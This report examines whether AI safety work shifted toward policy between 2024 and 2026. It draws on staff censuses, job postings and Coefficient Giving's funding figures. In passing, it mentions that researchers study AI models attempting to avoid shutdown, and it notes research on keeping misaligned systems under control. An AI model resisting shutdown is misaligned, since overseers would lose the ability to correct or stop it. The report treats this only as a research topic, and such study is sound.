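# Did AI safety shift toward policy and legislation? Staff, money and lawmaking, 2024–2026

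## What counts as policy work, and where the field stood at the start of 2024

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, mainly catastrophes such as the use of AI to design biological weapons or the loss of human control over very capable systems. The field grew out of philosophy and mathematics in the 2000s and stayed tiny for most of its history. In 2022 perhaps 400 people worldwide worked on it full time, most of them on technical problems. Philanthropists paid for much of the work. The largest was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

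From 2024 the field became far more visible in politics. People worried about catastrophic risk backed state bills in California and New York, helped draft European rules and spent money on US congressional elections. It is harder to tell whether the field's new staff and money also went mainly to policy, partly because much of the work falls between engineering and regulation.

### Policy work, technical research and the border between them

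Policy work is research, advice, drafting, lobbying, advocacy and campaigning meant to change what governments or companies must do about AI. A lawyer who drafts a bill requiring large AI companies to publish their safety plans does policy work, and so does a volunteer who calls legislators about it. Many writers call all of this "governance". In some headcounts it falls under "non-technical", a broader category that also includes forecasters, grantmakers and people who study the field itself.

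Technical research is work on AI systems themselves, either to make them safer or to measure their dangers. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a statement of Open Philanthropy's strategy by two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, mentions classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful answers from a model so that the company can block them.

Technical governance is technical work done to inform or enforce rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) catalogues such work, including verifying where chips are located. A government that bans the export of advanced AI chips cannot enforce the ban unless its inspectors can find out where the chips are, and hardware engineers would need to build a reliable way to do that.

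Reuel and colleagues classify technical governance as governance because of its purpose. It aims to help officials see where they need to intervene, compare their options, or enforce their decisions, rather than to make an AI system safer directly. A headcount that sorts people by training would put the engineers who do this work on the technical side.

Model evaluations, which test what a system can do and how dangerous it might be, are hard to classify as technical or policy work. Reuel and colleagues list reliable evaluations among the problems of technical governance. Berger and Oehlsen put evaluations in a category called "visibility", separate from both technical and policy safeguards. Headcounts of the field have mostly treated evaluators as technical researchers. Hiring a hundred evaluators could therefore count as a shift toward policy under one classification and away from it under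 another.

Individual jobs raise the same difficulty. EU Careers (2026), the recruitment service for European Union institutions, advertised for technology specialists to help supervise and enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Those hired may build benchmarks and evaluate general-purpose models, but they may also investigate companies suspected of breaking the Act. An earlier notice, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, advertised a post in the European Commission office that oversees such models. The person hired would help shape codes of practice, in an office that was also developing evaluation tools. *Technical governance*, a career review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that some of these roles are less technical than their titles suggest, and that people in them may spend more time writing and talking about technical subjects than building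 anything. The safest approach is to count such people first as policy staff and then as technical staff, and see whether the answer changes.

### Three things a "shift toward policy" can mean

A shift toward policy may mean that policy work grew faster than technical research, or that it took the larger share of new posts or new funding. It may also mean only that policy drew more attention, with more news stories, more hearings and more discussion within the field.

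Policy work can grow faster than technical research without getting most of the new hires or becoming the larger group. In a hypothetical field with 100 policy staff and 300 technical staff, each group gains 100 people. Policy staff double while technical staff grow by a third, so policy grows three times as fast. But policy gets only half of the 200 new posts, and technical staff still outnumber policy staff by two to one.

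The word "disproportionate" can be made to fit either reading. Half of the new posts is a lot for a group that began with a quarter of the staff, and policy's share of the whole field does rise, from 25% to 33%. The relation holds generally. Let P and T be the starting numbers of policy and technical staff, and p and t the numbers each side gains. Then

p/P > t/T exactly when p/(p + t) > P/(P + T).

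Policy work grows faster whenever its share of the new posts exceeds its share of the old ones. Taking the larger share of the new posts requires p > t, which is a harder condition for whichever group starts out smaller. A small group can therefore grow faster year after year without ever taking the larger share of the new posts.

Funders usually announce commitments, which are sums they have approved but may pay out over several years. One large commitment can make a single year look like a change of direction even when actual spending changes slowly.

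Attention is the easiest of the three to notice but probably the worst guide to staffing, because a governor's veto makes the news however many people worked on the bill.

### The people in the field in 2022

The usual baseline is an estimate for 2022 of about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and about 100 in non-technical work. (A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person working full time, or several part-time workers who add up to one.) It is based on separate estimates for each organisation on a list, made using staff pages, enquiries, publication records and LinkedIn. The technical total was 277 (range 99 to 558) and the non-technical total was 86 (range 41 to 203).

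No named organisation on the non-technical list had more than about ten people, while the largest on the technical list, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had about 25. The non-technical total of 93 was less certain than the technical total. One reader who reviewed an early version argued for about 55, because several of the university centres and think tanks on the list had only a few staff working on catastrophic risk.

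80,000 Hours separately estimated that there were about 400 people in the same year, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest did strategy or governance research and advocacy. The post *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* explains the three methods behind that figure. The averages below come from the post, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

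| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a public database | 196 | 151 | 44% |
| An estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted, which also covers academic work | 580 | 100 | 15% |
| The 300-and-100 estimate described above, with small changes | 267 | 81 | 23% |

Estimates of the policy share of the field in 2022 range from 15% to 44%, depending on who counted and how. The second headline estimate partly reuses the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A later count using a different method could find a large shift even if nobody had changed jobs.

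In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the number of people in the field from 300 to 400, and the share doing technical work from about two thirds to about three quarters. It said the new total was meant as a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers.

### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

The politics of AI changed in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, 80,000 Hours linked the growing interest in regulating AI to the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States set up government bodies, called AI safety institutes, to test advanced models.

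The fullest account of 2023 from inside the field comes from its main funder, Open Philanthropy. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) cited the new legislation, high-level meetings and new institutes as signs that politicians would now consider a much wider range of measures. He also wrote that organisations Open Philanthropy supported had contributed to the British summit and the US executive order on AI, and that policymakers would have been slower to act without the funder's earlier efforts. He was judging his own organisation's grants, so the last claim in particular deserves some caution, but the change in political mood is much less open to doubt.

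Funding lagged well behind attention to AI safety. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in late 2022, which ended its Future Fund, a large donor to the field. Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about half during 2022 before recovering part of the loss. Berger described the expansion of 2023 as "more about staffing than funding". Open Philanthropy was hiring grantmakers for future years, but its grants against catastrophic risks of all kinds, including pandemics, had not yet increased much.

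### Policy money before SB 1047

Within that fairly flat total, money for governance was rising. An unofficial tally of published grants puts it at $0.4 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in 2020. It more than doubled the next year, to $3.6 million, then nearly tripled to $10.3 million in 2022 and reached $18.4 million a year later. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, which means governance took about 43% of the two combined. California's SB 1047, the first of the big state bills, did not exist until the following year, so the fight over it cannot have been what drew these funders toward policy.

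In May 2023, for example, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $3 million to GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance and trains people who want to enter the field (*Centre for the Governance of AI*, 2023). The grant was general support for this work, made about nine months before the California bill.

The emphasis on research was deliberate. Open Philanthropy explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that it often could not tell whether a policy would help or hurt. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. A funder in that position has good reason to pay for study and training before campaigns. By 2025 the organisation had grown more confident, and Berger and Oehlsen named a California bill, SB 53, among the proposals they found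 valuable.

I would not rely much on the exact size of the rise, though, or use it to establish a trend.

The tally shows a 46-fold increase between 2018 and 2023, but from a very low start, and single grants are very large relative to the early totals. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, about seven times the tally's governance total for 2020.

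How grants are classified matters as much as timing. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which the tally counts as technical safety. Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35% and 90% of the grant supported governance, which would move between $10.5 million and $27 million from technical safety to governance. Of the 37 grants on its governance list up to 2020, it judged 15 to be only partly for governance, and it called the percentages "just guesses".

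Older totals for the whole field are no more reliable. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites one estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, which is less than a third of the OpenAI grant. It cites another of about $40 million in 2019 from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. It is clear enough that governance funding grew before 2024, but the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year and on which spending is counted.

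### Main events, February 2024 to November 2026

- **February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden administration's executive order on AI.
- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
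- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **August 2025:** Technology investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections).
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
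- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- **May 2026:** European negotiators provisionally agree on the first amendments to the AI Act.
- **November 2026:** US voters elect a new Congress in the midterm elections.

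## Counting the people: the 2025 census of AI safety organisations

The usual figures for 2022, about 300 people in technical research and 100 in non-technical work, come from Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). When he counted again in September 2025, for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical safety and 500 on non-technical work.

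McAleese did not count staff in the same way for 2022 and 2025, which makes his two posts hard to compare. Together they suggest a very large shift, with technical staff doubling in three years and non-technical staff growing fivefold. His 2025 tables alone show technical staff growing by 56% since 2022 and non-technical staff by 66%, but they capture only growth from new organisations.

### How McAleese made the count

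McAleese built two spreadsheets, one of technical organisations and one of non-technical ones, and recorded each organisation's founding year, category and estimated number of full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs). He looked for organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data with him. McAleese based his staff estimates on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called each final number "an intuitive guess".

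Only some staff at large organisations work on AI safety, so McAleese had to estimate how many. For the non-technical list, he guessed the fraction. For AI companies, he started from published research agendas and tried to count only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader found the Anthropic and DeepMind figures surprisingly low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that he might have undercounted, since both companies had grown quickly and may have many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

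The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley is a good example of how rough the guesses are. It had about 25 people in the 2022 count and 10 in 2025, but a researcher who works there put the true number at about 18. CHAI may have shrunk, but guesswork probably explains much of the fall.

The post also exists in two versions, which is why people quote different totals from it. In the earlier one, McAleese listed 645 technical FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025, and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organisations. A reader then noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and McAleese said this was a mistake. The later version lists Apart once, with 30 people, and gives a total of 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations.

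The later version also raises the non-technical total to 500 people at 49 organisations. The table printed beneath it still has the old 45 organisations and 489 people, so the calculations below use 489. (The technical table still has the old total of 645 at the bottom too, but its rows add up to 629.)

### Growth from 2022 to 2025

Going from 300 to 600 in three years takes growth of 26% a year. Going from 100 to 500 takes 71%:

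(600/300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26

(500/100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.71

These rates are misleading because McAleese used a longer list of organisations in 2025 than in 2022. He also gave each organisation a single staff figure and applied it to every year since its founding. His table lists GovAI, the governance research centre, with 40 people and a founding date of 2018, so his charts show it with 40 people in every year from 2018 on. For the older post, he had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its size at the time.

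Adding up the rows by founding year gives the number of people that the 2025 tables imply for earlier dates.

| McAleese's 2025 tables, added up by founding year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations founded by the end of 2022 | 386 | 294 |
| Organisations founded in 2023 | 136 | 88 |
| Organisations founded in 2024 or 2025 | 107 | 107 |
| Organisations that closed in 2024 | −25 | none listed |
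| Active in September 2025 | 604 | 489 |

In 2022 McAleese counted about 100 non-technical people, but his 2025 table implies 294 for the end of that year. The gap for technical people is much smaller, with 300 counted in 2022 and 386 implied by the 2025 table. Comparing the headline totals of the two posts therefore overstates growth since 2022 by about 200 non-technical people and fewer than 100 technical people.

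Some of that growth is real. In 2022 McAleese listed no named non-technical organisation with more than about ten people, and GovAI now has 40. The rest comes from organisations that already existed in 2022 but that he had missed, left out or counted more narrowly. The two posts don't have enough detail to separate new staff from newly counted staff.

If we count only the changes from organisations opening and closing, technical staff grew by 56% between the end of 2022 and September 2025, and non-technical staff by 66%. Policy still grew faster, but the gap is far smaller than in the headline totals, where technical staff doubled and non-technical staff grew fivefold. One reader of the post concluded that governance had grown more slowly than technical safety over the last three years.

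An estimate McAleese made in March 2024 also suggests that the 2025 tables overstate the field's earlier size. In the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he took his 2022 total of 400 and applied the 28% annual growth from his old model for a year and a half, which gave about 580 people in the whole field. The 2025 tables imply 904 for the end of 2023, over 50% more.

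### The fitted growth rates

McAleese also fitted curves to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. He found that an exponential curve, growing 21% every year, fitted the technical staff totals best, and that a straight line fitted the non-technical totals well. The later version of the post gives that line a growth rate of about 30% a year, so a reader could easily conclude that policy grew nearly one and a half times as fast as technical research.

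Linear growth, however, has no fixed percentage rate, because it adds the same number of people every year and the percentage falls as the total rises. The 30% is probably the average annual rate between the first and last years of the series. The non-technical table has 10 people in 2010, all at DeepMind, and 489 in 2025. Compound growth from 10 to 489 over fifteen years works out at 29.6% a year.

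If the figure comes from there, it depends heavily on those ten people. McAleese said his technical figure for DeepMind was probably too high for 2010, the year the company began, and the same is surely true of his figure for its policy staff. Starting from one person instead of ten would give growth of 51% a year.

The 21% growth rate for technical staff has a similar weakness. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic AI risk in 2015, while the post's chart shows roughly 50, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. An early overcount makes later growth look slower. Both fitted rates also average over fifteen years, so neither is much evidence of growth in 2024 and 2025.

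### 107 against 107

The fights over state bills began in 2024, so organisations founded since then are the most relevant part of the census. The 20 technical organisations among them have 107 FTEs in total, as do the 13 non-technical ones, which are therefore larger on average.

The tables imply that there were 522 technical and 382 non-technical staff at the end of 2023. Over about the next 21 months, new organisations increased technical staff by 20% and non-technical staff by 28%. Policy had 42% of the old posts and got 50% of the new ones, a disproportionate share by that measure.

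The result depends on the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission and accounts for 50 of the 107 new non-technical staff. Without it, the number of non-technical staff grew by 15%, and their share of the field stayed at 42%.

The Office could be left out because its staff are civil servants whom the European Union hired to enforce a law, and the field's own funding did not pay for them. But the Office is the largest newcomer on the policy side, so a fair comparison would also leave out the largest on the technical side, Goodfire, an interpretability company with 29 people. With both removed, each side grew by 15%.

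McAleese also classified similar bodies differently. He split Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) into 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff, but counted all 50 people at the European AI Office as non-technical. The Office also recruits technology specialists to evaluate models. If he had split its staff in the same proportion as the British institute's, about 33 would count as technical. New organisations would then have added 27% to the technical side and 19% to the non-technical side.

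| Growth from organisations founded in 2024 or 2025 | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| All new organisations | 20% | 28% |
| Without the European AI Office | 20% | 15% |
| Without the European AI Office and Goodfire | 15% | 15% |
| European AI Office split like the British institute | 27% | 19% |
| Evaluators counted as policy staff | 25% | 22% |

Three technical entries ended in 2024, with 25 people between them: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a research group at New York University, and the technical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Subtracting these people cuts technical growth since the end of 2023 from 20% to about 16%, or to about 15% using the totals in the earlier version of the post. The non-technical table has no column for closures, so its growth can't be corrected in the same way.

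MIRI also appears in the non-technical table, as an advocacy organisation that started in 2024 with five people. Those five count toward the 107, although MIRI existed before 2024. Because the census counts people by organisation, it cannot show who else moved from research to policy, or from one policy group to another.

The last row of the table counts the evaluators as policy staff. McAleese lists 100 of them on the technical side: 50 at the British institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. All three organisations date from 2023 in his table. With this change, technical research grows faster than policy in 2024 and 2025, because the policy side starts from a larger base.

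Over the longer period, counting evaluators as policy staff has the opposite effect, and a much bigger one. From the end of 2022 to September 2025, policy staff would have grown by 100% instead of 66%, and technical staff by 31% instead of 56%. Policy staff would also be the majority of the field, 589 people against 504. How these 100 people are classified affects the three-year comparison more than any of the new advocacy groups does.

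### What readers objected to

The CHAI researcher made the most basic objection in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He wrote that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, but that many people work on AI safety elsewhere, particularly academics, some of whom work on safety more or less full time without using the label. He accepted that the count also included some staff who do other work, but expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese agreed and said he might add an "other" category. Another reader pointed out that social scientists have also produced a very large literature on AI governance, so some of the missing academics belong on the policy side.

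The same researcher said that Chinese groups were missing from the technical list, even some that call themselves AI safety groups. The list does include one research group at Peking University, with 10 people. McAleese asked for names to add. His only stated criterion was that he included the organisations he could find that focused on AI safety or contributed significantly to it.

A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge objected that the non-technical list overcounted people at broad institutes. McAleese had credited the centre with 25 people, but it covers many topics in ethics and the humanities, and the member thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. He expected the same problem at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese said he might have overestimated in some cases and could lower the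 figure.

With this correction, policy work would have grown slightly faster in 2024 and 2025 than McAleese's figures show. Both institutes are older than 2024, so counting only a quarter of their 40 people removes 30 from the starting total but does not change the count of 107 newcomers. Non-technical growth since the end of 2023 would rise from 28% to 30%.

The Cambridge reader also asked why DeepMind was on the lists when other leading companies were not. OpenAI does appear on both sides of the printed tables, with 15 technical and 10 non-technical staff. Anthropic has 40 technical staff but no policy entry, Meta has only a technical entry, and xAI has no entry. McAleese promised to add more companies to the non-technical list. Leaving out Anthropic's policy staff makes the policy side look smaller than it was, but without a founding date or headcount for them, it is hard to say how including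 them would change its growth.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. He now counted more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where his older post had fewer than 50. The commenter argued that if McAleese always finds people years after they start, he may be missing a third to a half of the field today. McAleese gave two other explanations, that his list of organisations was longer and that he had applied present staff numbers to past years. The second is a good explanation, and it means the higher 2016 figure is partly an error about 2016, which makes it weaker evidence that the 2025 count is missing people.

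### The missing American policy groups

Readers named three policy groups missing from the census: Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese said he had not come across them in his search. None is American, and missing American groups matter more here because so much of the political activity took place in Washington and the state capitals.

The printed table omits RAND, a large think tank with researchers on AI risk, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government offices. It also omits the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state bills. It includes few American campaigners, with seven people at Encode AI, five on the policy side of the Center for AI Safety, and one at the AI Policy Institute. The later version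 adds four organisations, but they have only 11 people in total and could fill little of this gap.

These omissions make the policy total too low, but their effect on growth depends on when the missing groups began. Adding 50 missing people, for example, would lower non-technical growth since the end of 2023 from 28% to 25% if their organisations all existed before 2024, or raise it to 41% if all were newer. McAleese's method would still miss any group that started in 2023 with three people and had thirty by 2025, a common growth pattern for advocacy organisations.

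### Papers, job advertisements and training places

The number of research papers on AI safety grew far faster than the number of people in the census. A search of the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once, found 427 papers in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The annual count more than quadrupled from 2023 to 2025. In a separate, rougher search, the number of papers on interpretability rose from 125 in 2023 to 657 in 2025.

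Dividing the paper counts by McAleese's totals gives about 1.7 papers per technical FTE in 2023 and 6.3 in 2025. Researchers are very unlikely to have become almost four times as productive. Many authors probably work outside the organisations on his list, as the CHAI researcher argued, and others may have started using safety terms for work they were already doing.

Paper counts also understate policy work, since lobbyists and legislative staff rarely publish preprints. The nearest equivalent for policy is the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar. McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. That number rose at least sixfold, while the number of safety papers rose ninefold over the same years. Both figures depend on people choosing a label, so they are better evidence of the two subjects' growing popularity than of how many people took jobs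 in them.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the charity's job board averaged 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024, although research remained the most common requirement. The increase came as 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings, and its staff had also become better at finding jobs to list, so some of the rise may reflect where they were looking.

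Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses a longer run of data from the same board, covering the AI safety and security roles posted between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with one or more skills.

| Employer | Postings | Tagged policy | Tagged research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 24% | 43% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 30% | 47% |
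| Public institutions | 386 | 55% | 48% |
| UK AI Security Institute alone | 215 | 39% | 54% |
| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% | 86% |

Policy appears in about a quarter of the postings, while non-technical staff make up 45% of the people in McAleese's tables. This makes it unlikely that most of the jobs advertised in those three years were in policy. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Zurek's data include many information security jobs at AI companies that McAleese would probably not count. "Research" on the board can also mean legal or policy research, and 414 of the 890 postings with a policy tag also have a research tag. Finally, one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

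Governments are the clear exception. Outside the British institute, about three quarters of the postings from public institutions called for policy skills. At the British institute, 39% of postings were tagged policy, which fits fairly well with McAleese's classification of a third of its staff as non-technical. Zurek did not break the tags down by year, so her figures cannot show whether policy's share rose.

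Training places point more strongly toward technical work. One estimate from spring 2026, based partly on unpublished data, is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships during the year, most of them apparently technical. About 15 to 20 other fellowships prepare people for governance and policy, and they probably have graduates in the mid-hundreds. Most fellows are junior, and many will not find jobs in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the more prestigious programmes. If even a quarter of 2,000 research fellows found technical jobs, they would add 500 people in one year to the technical side of the field, which McAleese put at 604.

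## Following the money: Coefficient Giving and the other large funders

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI commitments, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In about September 2026, it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also gives the earlier totals. Its technical safety team accounted for most of the 2025 increase. Technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

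| Coefficient Giving's AI commitments | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | $168M | $351M | 109% |
| Technical safety | $46M | $157M | 241% |
| Remainder, by subtraction | $122M | $194M | 59% |
| Technical share of the total | 27% | 45% | |

Technical safety therefore received $111 million of the extra $183 million, or 61%. A year earlier, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) had put technical commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million. Using that figure would raise the 2024 share to 30% and change little else.

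### Where the policy grants are

The remaining $194 million probably includes only a little policy funding. Coefficient Giving describes the totals as covering its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", which, taken literally, excludes policy.

Coefficient Giving's governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement the funder published in 2026. GCR, short for global catastrophic risks, is the division that handles AI and biosecurity. The $140 million may be part of the $351 million or in addition to it.

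| 2025 | If the $351M includes governance | If governance is extra |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $157M (45%) | $157M (32%) |
| Governance team | $140M (40%) | $140M (29%) |
| Other AI work | $54M (15%) | $194M (40%) |
| Total | $351M | $491M |

The funder's other figures fit better if the governance team's $140 million is separate from the $351 million for AI. In November 2025 Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing*, forecast "well over $500M" in AI and biosecurity grants for the year. The $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity add up to only $416 million, but including the $140 million for governance brings the total to $556 million. A public digest of AI safety funders from summer 2026 also supports this reading. It counts about $400 million in published 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and a related catastrophic-risk fund, which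 is already more than $351 million.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Some of the grants in the November forecast may have been delayed until 2026, and the digest's count may include grants that have little to do with AI. The published total also probably includes some governance grants. Coefficient Giving cited a grant to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, as an example of its growing AI work, and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, helped recommend that grant.

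Either way, technical safety received slightly more than governance in 2025, about 53% of the two combined. The 45% share is less certain, because it falls to 32% if policy grants are not already included in the total.

### How fast governance funding grew

Coefficient Giving has not published a 2024 total for its governance grants, so only their minimum growth in 2025 can be calculated. If the published totals include governance grants, those grants came to at most $122 million in 2024 and grew by at least 15% in 2025. They would have matched the growth rate of technical safety grants only if they had totaled about $41 million in 2024.

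If the grants are extra, we can estimate them roughly from the November forecast. Rosenfeld and maura said that the 2025 total would be more than 60% above 2024's. If it grew by exactly 60%, to between $500 million and $556 million, the 2024 total was $313 million to $348 million. The published AI and biosecurity totals for that year add up to $198 million, which leaves $115 million to $150 million unexplained. If most of that went to governance, the team's giving hardly grew in 2025.

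This estimate is an upper limit for 2024, because the forecast growth was *more* than 60%. Other programmes, such as forecasting, may explain part of the gap. Technical giving more than tripled. Governance giving could have grown quickly from a lower base, but based on the available figures, it is unlikely to have grown that much.

### What each budget pays for

The division between the two teams' budgets does not exactly match the division between technical research and policy work. According to Berger, the technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents in 2024. This was about half of the team's giving that year. Governments and AI companies were already using some of the benchmarks to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. If evaluations count as policy work, only about $21 million of the team's 2024 giving went to technical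 research, based on the later total of $46 million.

The governance team also pays for technical work. Coefficient Giving lists evaluations, ways of verifying agreements, and information security in the team's portfolio. Information security includes protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Counting $20 million of this work as technical would raise the technical total from $157 million to $177 million and lower the governance total from $140 million to $120 million.

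The portfolio also extends to campaigning. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* is a job listing for a grantmaker to fund polling, coalition building and advertising campaigns about AI governance. The same team may therefore pay for a hardware study and for advertisements, and its total includes both.

Field-building is even harder to classify. Coefficient Giving has a separate field-building team, which supported courses, career advice and research mentorship in 2024. Its grants fall outside the $157 million even when they train technical researchers. In one project Berger described, software engineers built evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute, which most people would call technical work. A good part of the $194 million remainder may therefore have supported technical research indirectly. Governance funding also covers training,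 since Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited training and mentorship programmes.

Adding up the published grants would not give a reliable split. In the forum thread *$500M+/year in GCR spending*, a reader found only $240 million of 2025 grants on the funder's website, although the funder expected to make over $500 million. A staff member replied that the funder does not publish every grant and that the website lags behind. Berger had also warned that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the funder's main backer. Those other donors provided about 15% of the money the funder raised or directed in 2024.

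The database's categories also don't separate policy from technical work. Open Philanthropy filed two grants to GovAI under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a heading that also covers technical research. Someone would have to read each description to sort the grants, and could still miss the unpublished half of the money. There is no particular reason to think that half has the same mix of policy and technical work.

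### Why technical giving rose

Berger gave his reasons in March 2025. He called progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing". Governor Newsom had vetoed California's AI safety bill, and a much-discussed series of Senate forums had led to no meaningful legislation. Berger was also surprised by the strength of a new organised lobby against safety regulation, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped provoke it.

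He thought technical research had become more fruitful because researchers could now look for long-predicted dangers, such as attempts to avoid shutdown, in real models and test countermeasures. He expected the returns to keep growing, and he thought the funder had spent too slowly on this work and was now "playing catchup".

He attributed the slow spending to two causes. The funder had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and was slow to notice that better AI models had changed the prospects for such work. It had also struggled to hire. Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical grantmaking, chose in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities, and the funder failed to find a senior outsider to replace her. Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late that year.

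Technical funding was unusually low in 2024, which makes growth measured from that year look unusually strong. By one unofficial tally, the same funder gave $81.7 million to technical safety in 2021. Its technical giving more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, but it rose 92% over the four years from that 2021 figure, or about 18% a year.

Favaloro's team then invited proposals in several research areas, planning to give at least $40 million. It received enough good proposals to give far more. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical grants in 2025 and changed its approval process to handle them faster. Berger wrote that by then the field had promising research directions and mainly lacked money and people.

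Coefficient Giving could expand technical research without cutting policy work because its grants across all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, grew by over 50% in 2025. It was trying to expand policy work at the same time. Early in 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it advertised for a US policy adviser who would direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. Its governance team then had nine people and aimed to distribute over $150 million a year in the coming years, a little more than the "over $140 million" it reported for 2025.

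By November 2025, Coefficient Giving's governance team had 11 people and was still its largest AI team, according to *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. The technical team had tripled in a year to six. In 2025, the technical team moved about $26 million per person and the governance team about $13 million. Policy therefore received less money than technical safety, although it had nearly twice as many grantmakers.

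### The large grants of 2026

In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers would spend much of their time helping to start new organisations that could absorb money later. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The funder gave two main reasons for hurrying. It thought transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within a few years. It also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organisations to be ready to use their money. To move faster, it began requiring only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a typical grant.

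Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what the funder had given Epoch in the previous four years. A $10 million grant will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

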